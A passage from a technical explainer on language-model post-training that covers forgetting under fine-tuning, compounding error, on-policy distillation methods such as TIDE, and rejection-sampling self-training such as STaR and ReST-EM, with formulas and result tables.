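When scores run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.02 on every prompt limits the change in score to 0.2, and a distance of 0.5 or more guarantees nothing. Shenfeld and colleagues measure distance only on the new task, which does not limit the change in this way. They acknowledge that they do not know why changing a model's behavior on one task should disrupt another.

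### How correct labels interfere with other tasks

Wording may be one link between distribution mismatch and the loss of other abilities. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a simple model in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* in which each answer has several equivalent forms, such as "4" and "four". Each form's score is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its style, and the model outputs the form with the highest score.

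Suppose the correct answer to an old question is "yes". The model gives two ways of saying "yes" a score of 1.0 each and two ways of saying "no" a score of 0.5 each. It then trains on a new task whose teacher always uses the same form of "no". If this raises that form's score on the old question by 0.8 and lowers the other's by 0.8, the average score for "no" is still 0.5. But the teacher's form now scores 1.3, higher than either form of "yes", so a model that picks the highest-scoring answer gets the old question wrong, even though every label in the new task was correct.

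Liang and colleagues proved that SFT causes such errors, at least for a limited period of training, if the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other and the new prompts are off-centre in a certain sense. RL rewards all forms of a correct answer equally and causes no errors in their model. That result assumes that the student starts with no preference among the forms, which is hardly true of a real language model.

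*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to a narrower group of tokens, those where the student confidently predicts something other than the label. Leaving these tokens out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting. In the arithmetic example, the student gives "is" a probability of 0.9, but the label is "makes", which it gives 0.02. A token can also have a probability of 0.02 because the student considers fifty options equally likely, and learning it should then do less harm. The gradient across all the tokens' scores is only about a third larger for "makes" than for one of fifty equal options, so its size probably isn't the whole reason. Its direction may matter more, since the update has to suppress a word the student strongly prefers.

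Forgetting can also start when a model misjudges which task it is doing. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, illustrate this with a model that blends two linear predictors, or experts:

$$\hat{y} = g\, w_A^\top x + (1-g)\, w_B^\top x$$

Expert A, with weights $w_A$, handles an old task, expert B handles a new one, and $g$ is the share of the prediction that comes from A. Ideally $g$ would be zero on the new task, but the model misjudges some of the input and sets it to $\varepsilon$. If $r$ is the prediction's error in terms of the weights and $\Sigma$ describes how the new inputs vary, the gradients are

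$$\nabla_{w_A} L = \varepsilon\,\Sigma r, \qquad \nabla_{w_B} L = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma r$$

Each expert's correction is proportional to its share of the prediction, so the ratio of the correction to the old expert, A, to that of the new expert, B, is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, A changes one ninth as much as B. At 0.5 they change equally, and at 0.8 A changes four times as much as B.

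Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan assume, based on earlier experiments, that training a model thoroughly on one kind of task raises $\varepsilon$, because the model becomes more inclined to treat other input as that task. This would help explain why training on a teacher's answers made Qwen3-8B worse but improved its pretrained-only version. In their own tests, they trained earlier checkpoints of a model on new data and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model. This preserved old abilities better than training the finished model directly, and it also outperformed on-policy self-distillation.

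The two-expert model omits the condition that learning a new task harms the old one only if the two tasks' inputs have something in common, because the correction to expert A depends on the new task's inputs. Long reasoning traces on different subjects probably have much in common, which may be why training on traces from one subject affects performance on others.

### Answering with the student and the starting model together

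Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found forgetting in models that people already use. They compared 16 popular models fine-tuned for mathematics and programming with the models they were fine-tuned from, and trained three more to estimate the nutritional content of meals. Scores on general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. Without the nutrition models, the average drop over the remaining nine measures is about 24 points.

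One of the nutrition models misjudged its task and answered the message "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. After training on meals described in English, the models also almost always ignored the instruction to answer in the language of the query.

Tang and colleagues' remedy, SFT-as-context, needs no further training. The student answers the question first. The starting model then receives the question and the student's answer, is told to treat that answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. The table gives the average across the models for each subject.

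| Test | Starting model | Student | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics models) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming models) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| IFEval (mathematics models) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Conversational questions (programming models) | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Reply in the language of the query (nutrition models) | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Recognise a message that is not about food (nutrition models) | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

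When the starting model saw the student's first answer, the combination kept nearly all of the student's gains and recovered most of what the student had lost. A second look at the question was not enough by itself. When the starting model saw its own first answer instead, its nutrition estimates for English meals did not improve. When the student saw its own first answer, it replied in the right language only 1.3% of the time.

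The method is limited by how well the starting model can use the student's answer. A starting model with 7 billion weights often returned only the final mathematical result and ignored the formatting instructions, but one with 32 billion weights did this much less often. Tang and colleagues derive limits on the method's error, but they assume that a relevant answer from the student changes the starting model's behaviour and an irrelevant one mostly doesn't, which is much of what a theory would need to explain. The developer also has to keep both models and run them one after the other for every question, because the method doesn't improve the student itself.

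## Compounding errors and on-policy distillation

During SFT, the student learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it continues its own. If it makes a mistake the teacher would never have made, it has to continue from a kind of text its training did not cover, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and they call the resulting build-up of mistakes compounding error. Compounding error could limit a student even if training damaged none of its earlier abilities, and the harm should grow with the length of the answer.

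### A bound from imitation learning

The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, for example in steering a car. Suppose the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, measured in the situations that the expert gets into, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that over $T$ steps the total expected cost $J$ satisfies

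$$J_{\text{learner}} \le J_{\text{expert}} + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and, in the worst case, ruins every step after it. For example, a hypothetical learner with a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and no ability to recover, would ruin an average of 4.9 steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, almost four times as many. Real learners may do much better, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems where the total error grows with the square of the length.

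They also proved a better bound for a learner whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it gets into itself:

$$J_{\text{learner}} \le J_{\text{expert}} + uT\varepsilon$$

$u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant, and doubling the length of the answer only doubles the extra cost. If the expert can't recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

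Unlike the first bound, the second uses the learner's error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, so it helps only if training makes that error small. A learner that copies the expert well in situations the expert reaches may copy it badly in others. Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger to address this. In each round, the learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on all the examples collected so far. They used DAgger to train programs to play a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

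### Deviations and errors in text

For a language model, each step is a token. If a student deviates from its teacher on 0.1% of tokens, the probability that a 1,000-token answer never deviates is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, it is about 0.00005.

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because a deviation need not be an error. A student that writes "That is 12" where the teacher would have written "That makes 12" is still right. In the earlier example, the teacher itself chose "makes" 60% of the time and "is" 30% of the time, so two of its own answers would often differ at that word. Reasoning models can also notice a mistake and correct it. Lambert calls the bound "more of an analogy" for language models, because it counts disagreements while distillation compares probabilities. The bound describes how badly errors could build up, and only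 experiments can determine how much they do.

### One round of on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to text. Agarwal and colleagues introduced one version in 2023, and Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, introduced another at about the same time. In the simple form that Thinking Machines used in 2025, a round of training goes as follows:

1. The student writes several answers to each prompt.
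2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token of those answers. This needs only one pass through the text, because the teacher writes nothing.
3. The program gives each token a score, $a_t = \log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t)$, where $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p$ is the student's.
4. The update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.
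5. The student writes new answers with its changed weights, and the round starts again.

After "That", the student in the arithmetic example writes "is" 90% of the time. The teacher gives this word a probability of 0.3, so its score is $\log(0.3/0.9)$, or −1.10. The student writes "makes" 2% of the time, and this word scores $\log(0.6/0.02)$, or 3.40. The average score over everything the student might write is −0.90, the negative of the reverse KL calculated earlier, so raising the average score lowers the reverse KL. But the large push towards "makes" comes only about once in fifty answers, because a word is scored only when the student writes it.

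Gu and colleagues scored each token by both its own probability and its effect on the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines scored only the token itself and saw no benefit from looking further ahead. Scoring tokens this way can miss the mistake that matters most to a user. In one Thinking Machines example, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly by itself, gives low probabilities to the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but it does not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the text before it. The method can still work if training corrects the earlier words, since the student then stops reaching the wrong conclusion.

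The early experiments used models that are now very old. Agarwal and colleagues trained T5 students with 77 to 800 million weights under a teacher with about 3 billion. On average, their method improved the students 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic word problems. In summarization and arithmetic, they used forward KL, and so did one of the earlier methods, which trained on human-written text. The advantage over that method therefore came from training on the student's text and not from a different divergence, which is fairly good evidence that exposure bias matters.

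### Results and compute cost

Thinking Machines started with the Qwen3-8B-Base student that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 updates, using roughly 77,000 prompts with four answers each. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the student and worked slightly better than the larger Qwen3-32B.

They estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. The additional SFT would take $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations for the student, plus $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ for the teacher to write the answers. On-policy distillation took about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ for both models together, even when they counted the teacher as the 32B model. The additional SFT would therefore take about nine times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the teacher's answers already existed, and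 about thirty times as much if the developer had to generate them.

The compute estimate for SFT is extrapolated from the trend up to 400,000 prompts, which may not have continued. On-policy distillation also came after a first round of SFT, which used more than twice as much of the student's compute as the entire on-policy stage.

The developers of Qwen3 had earlier compared the method with RL, in results that Thinking Machines quote:

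| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's text | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

RL gives the student one reward for a whole answer, while in distillation the teacher scores every token, so each answer provides much more information about what to change. The comparison favours distillation, though, because the 1,800 hours presumably exclude the time spent training the teacher. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL and then distilled the result into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had needed 70, because most of the RL training went into finding a good strategy that the copy could then learn quickly.

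The method can also restore abilities a model has forgotten. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which taught it facts about the company but made it worse at following instructions. To restore this ability, they then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts.

| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
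| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70% version after on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

The student recovered most of what it had lost on IFEval and kept its new knowledge. SFT on documents mixed with chat answers written by the original model had not preserved the original IFEval score, whatever the mixture.

A small experiment in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* suggests that training on its own text protects a student from forgetting, even when its teacher has forgotten something. The task was to fix a bug in a function while changing as little of the code as possible. One teacher had learned this by SFT and another by RL, and each then taught a student by on-policy distillation. The tests used kinds of bugs that training had not covered. A lower rewriting score is better.

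| Model | Working repairs | Unnecessary rewriting | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT teacher | 77.5% | 0.450 | 28.6 |
| Its student | 80.0% | 0.059 | 29.7 |
| RL teacher | 79.2% | 0.063 | 32.0 |
| Its student | 78.7% | 0.055 | 31.4 |

The SFT teacher rewrote far too much code, yet its student rewrote hardly any. One possible explanation is compounding error, where the teacher judged single tokens well but went wrong when it wrote whole functions. The post gives no firm explanation, and the experiment covers only one narrow task. The SFT teacher's student also did slightly worse on general programming than the RL teacher's student, so it may have inherited a little of its teacher's forgetting.

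### Loops that the teacher continues

On-policy distillation works only if the student writes text that the teacher can usefully grade. Agarwal and colleagues assumed that the student already writes reasonably well, and they started with students that had gone through SFT. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) skipped SFT and used Qwen3-8B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much smaller model that had only been pretrained, on about 17,000 mathematics prompts. They tested the student on nine mathematics benchmarks, with eight answers per problem. The prompt asked for the final answer in a box, and the grader marked unboxed answers as wrong.

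Plain on-policy distillation left the student's average accuracy unchanged at 6.9%. The average length of its responses rose from 13,465 to 22,395 tokens, and the share without a boxed answer rose from about 57% to 65.5%.

Many of the long answers were loops. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of answers with repeated text rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training. One student answer repeated the same fluent paragraph about the domain of a logarithm 399 times. In another, the student correctly found that resonance occurs at a frequency of 2, then invented and answered 149 more exercises before reaching the length limit.

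The teacher didn't correct these loops because repetition is easy to predict. After sixteen repetitions, the KL divergence between the two models was 63 times smaller than at the start. When Yu and colleagues cut off looping answers and let the teacher continue them, it carried on the same loop in 93% of cases. Almost every token inside a loop therefore has a score near zero, so training does nothing to end the loop. The researchers can only conjecture why loops became more common.

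Thinking Machines had described reverse KL as "unhackable", since a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. That is true of each next token, but a teacher that would never start a repetitive loop may still assign high probability to continuing one. Gu and colleagues had already seen small students produce repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. They reduced this by sampling each token from a mixture of the student's and teacher's probabilities, with a weight of 20% on the teacher's.

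### Repairing both kinds of mismatch

Yu and colleagues trace the failure to two kinds of disagreement that the plain score handles badly. In the first, the student writes a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability. The score $a_t$ has no lower limit in this case, and the worst 1% of tokens accounted for nearly half of the total gradient. In the second, the teacher gives high probability to a token that the student almost never writes. Where the teacher's most likely token was not among the student's top sixteen, the student typically gave it a probability of about 0.0002. The student would have to write thousands of answers from the same point to produce that token once, and training used four answers per prompt.

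Their method, TIDE, treats these cases separately and ignores positions where the models mostly agree. Among tokens the student overrates, it keeps the 20% of positions with the largest gap and replaces the score with

$$h(a_t) = 2\,(e^{a_t/2} - 1)$$

For small disagreements this is almost the same as $a_t$, but it never falls below −2. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, $a_t$ is −13.1 and the new score is about −2.

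For tokens the student underrates, TIDE doesn't wait for the student to write them. It takes the teacher's sixteen most likely tokens at each position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and measures how poorly the student covers them:

$$d_t = \sum_{v \in K_t} \bar{q}(v)\,\log\frac{\bar{q}(v)}{p(v)}$$

Here $K_t$ is the set of sixteen tokens and $\bar{q}$ is the rescaled teacher probability. TIDE trains the student to reduce $d_t$ at the 20% of positions where it is largest. If the set contained only "makes" and "is", the rescaled probability of "makes" would be 0.67. The student's score for "makes" would get an upward push of 0.65 each time the student reached that position, even if it wrote "is". Training this way is close to using forward KL on text the student wrote.

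The table gives averages over the nine benchmarks. Pass@8 is the share of problems that the student solved at least once in eight attempts. GRPO uses no teacher, and AOPD is another repaired version of on-policy distillation.

| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@8 | Average length in tokens | No boxed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.9 | 21.1 | 13,465 | about 57% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 6.9 | 25.3 | 22,395 | 65.5% |
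| GRPO | 16.3 | 29.5 | 5,261 | 17.1% |
| AOPD | 18.3 | 34.0 | 5,894 | 4.7% |
| TIDE | 20.3 | 34.2 | 7,294 | 5.4% |

TIDE tripled the student's accuracy and raised pass@8 from 25.3% with the plain method to 34.2%. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish and box an answer, since GRPO more than doubled accuracy without a teacher. AOPD also trains on the teacher's sixteen most probable tokens at some positions, and its pass@8 is nearly the same. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training directly on tokens the student rarely writes. When Yu and colleagues used only that half of TIDE, accuracy was 18.3%, but answers still averaged about 13,900 tokens, and shortening them required both halves.

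TIDE made much less difference when the student and teacher were already similar. With a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model as the student and a further-trained model of the same size as the teacher, TIDE raised accuracy from the plain method's 45.7% to 46.7%, and pass@8 from 61.8% to 65.0%. Starting with SFT might also prevent much of the trouble with a weak student, because it makes the student more likely to write the teacher's usual tokens. Thinking Machines recommend doing SFT first, but Yu and colleagues did not compare this approach with TIDE.

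### Teachers that follow a student's mistakes

Ordinary reasoning errors can also mislead a teacher. In a Korean example from *Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), the student repeatedly writes that a dodecagon, which has twelve sides, has ten. At the first two mentions, the teacher's most likely next token would have corrected the number to twelve. By the third, about 300 tokens into the answer, the teacher also predicted ten. The teacher in these experiments was the student's starting model with a reference solution added to its prompt, so it made this error despite having access to a correct solution.

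To measure this drift, Cho and colleagues chose problems that the student got wrong and the teacher got right on its own. They gave the teacher the beginning of the student's wrong answer and let it finish. The more of the student's answer the teacher was given, the less often it reached the correct result. The teacher began to agree with the student earlier in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Swahili.

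The better imitation-learning bound on error grows in proportion to length only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. A teacher that drifts, accepting a wrong step and reasoning from it, does not recover, so training on the student's own text no longer guarantees that error grows only in proportion to length.

Cho and colleagues respond by training on only the early part of each answer. They track how likely the student's text is under the teacher compared with the student:

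$$C_t = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\log\frac{q(y_s)}{p(y_s)}\Big)$$

A value near 1 means the two models assign the text similar probabilities. When $C_t$ stays above 0.9 for four tokens in a row, the method cuts the answer there. The models can also agree because the reasoning is correct, so the teacher then finishes the answer from the cut. The student trains on the part before the cut only if the teacher reaches the right result.

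The cut came after only 7% to 10% of the answer on average, so the method discards most of what the student writes, but it still improved accuracy. Averaged over ten languages, Qwen3-8B solved 22.4% of a set of hard mathematics problems before training, 22.5% after the best earlier version of the method and 25.1% after the new one. In the three languages with the least training data, its accuracy was 7.6% before training. The earlier versions lowered this to between 5.5% and 6.5%, while the new one raised it to 9.0%.

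An ablation with Qwen3-1.7B tests the two steps separately. Accuracy was 9.95% with whole answers, 10.76% with all the shortened answers, and 11.60% with only the shortened answers from which the teacher had recovered. The differences are small, but they suggest that a developer should check whether a teacher can still solve the problem from the student's text before using the teacher's scores.

### Access to the teacher

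The teacher has to score the student's text, so a developer can't use a teacher model whose owner sells only the text it generates. The basic version of on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token in the student's text, while TIDE also needs the teacher's sixteen most likely tokens at each position.

The two models need the same tokenizer, as in any method that matches token probabilities. If the student writes "12" as a single token and the teacher's tokenizer splits it into "1" and "2", the teacher has no single probability to compare with the student's. Lambert thinks this is part of the reason the method works best within a lab's own family of models, where the developer controls both the weights and the tokenizer. NVIDIA used it this way to train Nemotron 3 Ultra from more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*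 (2026).

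## Training on the student's own correct answers

A developer without access to a teacher's probabilities can still use rejection sampling, which needs only a way to check the student's answers. SFT on the answers that pass is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

### The procedure

1. The student writes $k$ answers to each prompt, sampled at random so that they differ.
2. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing the final number with a known result or by running code against tests.
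3. The developer keeps the correct answers, often up to a fixed number per prompt.
4. SFT on these answers trains either the current student or a fresh copy of the original model.
5. The trained model writes new answers, and the next round starts.

The first update on fresh samples is also a step of reinforcement learning, as Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, pointed out. Let the reward $r$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $P(x)$ be the student's chance of answering prompt $x$ correctly. The derivative of this chance with respect to the weights, known as the policy gradient, is

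$$\nabla P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Wrong answers contribute nothing to this average. Each correct answer contributes the gradient of its log-probability, which is the gradient of the SFT loss with its sign reversed. Lowering the SFT loss on the correct answers therefore raises the student's chance of success. The match is exact only while the answers come from the student's current weights, so it weakens with every further update on the same batch.

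The number of correct answers kept per prompt also affects how much each problem influences training. If the developer samples five answers per problem and keeps every correct one, a problem the student solves 80% of the time supplies four labels on average, and one it solves 10% of the time supplies half a label. If the developer keeps only one correct answer per solved problem, each solved problem contributes $\nabla P / P$ on average, which is the gradient of $\log P$. This gives hard problems more influence, provided that the student solves them at least once.

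### STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights that could barely reason. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, had the model write its reasoning and an answer to each training question, and kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. For questions it got wrong, they showed it the correct answer as a hint and asked again, then removed the hint from the training prompt. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-J each round and stopped when accuracy no longer rose. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and on GSM8K.

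| Training | CommonsenseQA | Training questions used | GSM8K | Training questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | – | 3.1 | – |
| SFT on final answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 100% | 5.8 | 100% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 69.7% | 10.1 | 25.0% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 86.7% | 10.7 | 28.7% |

In STaR, GPT-J performed better after training on its own reasoning than after training on the full set of answers without reasoning. When it was given hints while generating that reasoning, it nearly matched a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size. The two training sets differ both in who wrote them and in whether they include reasoning. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to reason from its own text, but it doesn't show that this text is better training data than another model's.

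Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied the idea to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, samples many solutions per problem instead of using hints, which in early tests led to many solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. The training sets contained 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems.

The name refers to expectation-maximization, a standard two-step algorithm in statistics. The first step finds the target distribution, which is the current model with its wrong answers removed:

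$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The second step fits a model to samples from this target. The samples stay fixed during this step, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method needs much less compute for large models. In theory, each round raises a lower bound on the log of the success rate or leaves it unchanged, but this guarantee covers only the training problems. After a single round, a student that fitted $q$ perfectly would solve every problem it had ever solved, but it might still fail on new ones.

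In both subjects, the models gained more from their own filtered solutions than from human-written ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, probably because the models were overfitting to a small set of problems. Singh and colleagues also compared fine-tuning the original pretrained model in each round with continuing from the previous round's model. Restarting from the original model worked about as well on the training task and much better on other tasks, so it seems to limit forgetting.

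### Comparisons at equal data

Human solutions are a weak baseline for judging the value of a model's own answers, since they are often terse and unlike what a model would write. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math*, used a stronger baseline. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, then trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on them. The trained model attempted each problem 100 times. The researchers kept up to four different correct solutions per problem and used them to train a fresh copy of the pretrained model.

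The fresh copy did about as well as a model trained on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems. Doubling the number of problems would cut errors by only about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH, though, based on Setlur and colleagues' estimate that the error rate falls roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems.

Some of the benefit came from having several solutions per problem. With only one solution per problem, training on the student's own solutions still beat training on the stronger models' by more than 1%. The pretrained model also assigned higher probability to the student's own solutions, which fits the idea that unlikely tokens make a label harder to learn from. But the copy of the student that wrote these solutions had already trained on GPT-4's and Gemini's answers to the same problems. The student may therefore have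 benefited from a stronger model's knowledge in more familiar wording, so the experiment doesn't show that the stronger models were unnecessary.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Small models take less computation to sample from, so a developer can generate more attempts per problem with the same hardware and time. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared data from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, using the same amount of computation for each. The computation needed to generate a token is proportional to the number of weights, so the smaller model got three attempts for each one by the larger. If the smaller model solves a problem 30% of the time and the larger one 45%, at least one of the smaller model's three attempts succeeds in 66% of cases, compared with 45% for the larger model's single attempt.

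On MATH, the smaller model's data had correct solutions for a larger share of the problems than the larger model's data did. The difference was 11 percentage points when the larger model had one attempt per problem and 6 points when it had ten. The table gives the relative gain in the student's accuracy from training on the smaller model's solutions instead of the larger model's.

| Student | 3 attempts against 1 | 30 attempts against 10 |
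|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, which wrote neither set | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, which wrote the smaller model's set | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma2-27B, which wrote the larger model's set | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Gemma2-9B learned more from its own solutions than from a stronger model's, but the difference was only about one and a half points of accuracy at the low budget. Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the last row, where Gemma2-27B did better with the weaker model's solutions than with its own. So covering more problems mattered more there than which model wrote the solutions. The two models belong to the same family, which probably limited the harm from unfamiliar wording.

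When both models had the same number of attempts, training on the larger model's data gave better results, so the advantage of the weaker model's data depends on a limited budget. It also depends on filtering solutions against known answers. Without that filter, neither source was consistently better. Results in programming were also mixed. Bansal and colleagues found the largest gains with two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. At August 2024 prices, 35 solutions from Flash cost the same as one from Pro, and training on them raised accuracy by 11% to 32% relative to training on Pro's data.

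### Problems that the student rarely solves

A student can't learn from a problem it never solves. The chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent attempts, often called coverage, is

$$C_k = 1 - (1-P)^k$$

If the student attempts each problem five times, it has an 83% chance of producing at least one correct answer to a problem it solves 30% of the time, but only a 5% chance for a problem it solves 1% of the time. If a training set has 1,000 problems of each kind and the developer keeps every correct answer, the easier problems supply 1,500 answers on average and the harder ones supply 50. About 97% of the training answers are then for problems the student could already often solve.

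More attempts raise coverage of the harder problems slowly, to 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after about 300. Capping the number of answers per problem evens out the labels but adds no new problems. In STaR, the share of GSM8K questions used never rose much above a quarter, and hints accounted for only 0.5% of the training set. Limited coverage may partly explain why rejection sampling helped Qwen3-8B so little in Huang and colleagues' programming experiment.

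### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The usual check covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning passes whenever that answer is correct. This happens most often when guessing is easy, as on CommonsenseQA, where a random choice is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied answers to solve more problems, but this produced more correct answers with bad reasoning and consistently worse models. In arithmetic, the written steps gradually became meaningless.

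To test the harm directly, Setlur and colleagues took correct solutions and inserted steps that usually led the student to a wrong answer. Every solution still ended correctly and would have passed the check, but a model trained on them did worse than the model that had written the originals. The same problem may explain why accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K eventually fell, when they added more of the student's solutions to a fixed number of problems.

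Bansal and colleagues' results are more reassuring. In their human ratings for MATH, the smaller model reached right answers by wrong reasoning 7 percentage points more often than the larger one. But students trained on the smaller model's solutions made such errors no more often than students trained on the larger model's. Natural mistakes are varied and may partly cancel out, whereas Setlur and colleagues deliberately chose harmful mistakes.

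Wrong answers also contain information that the filter discards. Setlur and colleagues searched eight wrong solutions per problem for the first step in each from which the student was least likely to recover, even with five tries. They then trained the student to make that step less likely than the correct solution. They estimated that this had the same effect as using eight times as much data, compared with twice as much for filtering alone. Contrasting whole right and wrong solutions, without locating the bad step, gave no improvement over SFT.

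If the developer doesn't have the correct answers, the student's most frequent answer to each question can stand in for the correct one. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, trained Llama3-8B this way on six reasoning datasets, with 15 attempts per question. They then removed the 20% of remaining answers whose loss differed most, in either direction, from the average loss on a small set of human-written solutions. Average accuracy was 22.1% before training, 34.0% after training on all the majority answers and 40.4% with the extra filter. Having the model judge its own answers worked nearly as well, at 38.7%. So a student's own text can still include answers that are bad to learn from. Comparing losses is a crude way to find them, because two very different texts can have the same loss.

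### Repeated rounds and variety

The ideal target $q$ removes wrong answers but leaves the proportions among the correct ones unchanged. If the student solves a problem by algebra in 90% of its correct answers and by drawing a diagram in 10%, a perfect fit would preserve that split. But real rounds use few samples, and with four correct answers per problem, there is a 66% chance ($0.9^4$) that none of them uses a diagram. Training hard on such a set teaches the student to use only algebra on most of these problems, and the next round starts from a narrower range of answers. Always taking the most likely token, as STaR did, removes the rarer method in one round.

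The measured loss of variety has been milder than this argument suggests, at least over a few rounds. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved both the accuracy of single answers and the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts. If variety had collapsed, several attempts would have helped hardly more than one. Restarting from the pretrained model each round probably helped preserve variety, because any narrowing could then carry over only through the data.

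### Training on unchecked answers

Some recent models improve when trained on their own answers even if the answers aren't checked for correctness. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six models each wrote one solution to about 10,000 competition programming problems. The researchers removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then trained each model on its own solutions. The table shows scores on LiveCodeBench v6 for one attempt and for the best of five (pass@5).

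| Model | One attempt | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 |

All six models improved, but the three reasoning models gained only 2 to 5 points on single attempts. The benchmark has just 131 problems, and the researchers used it to explore the method's settings, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. On an older and larger set of problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained 0.8 points and Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5.

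The improvement comes from the way the program samples the training text. It divides the token scores by a number called the temperature, and values above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely. It then cuts off the least likely tokens altogether. If $S$ is the set of tokens that remain and $T$ is the temperature, the training target for a token $k$ in $S$ is

$$Q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j^{1/T}}$$

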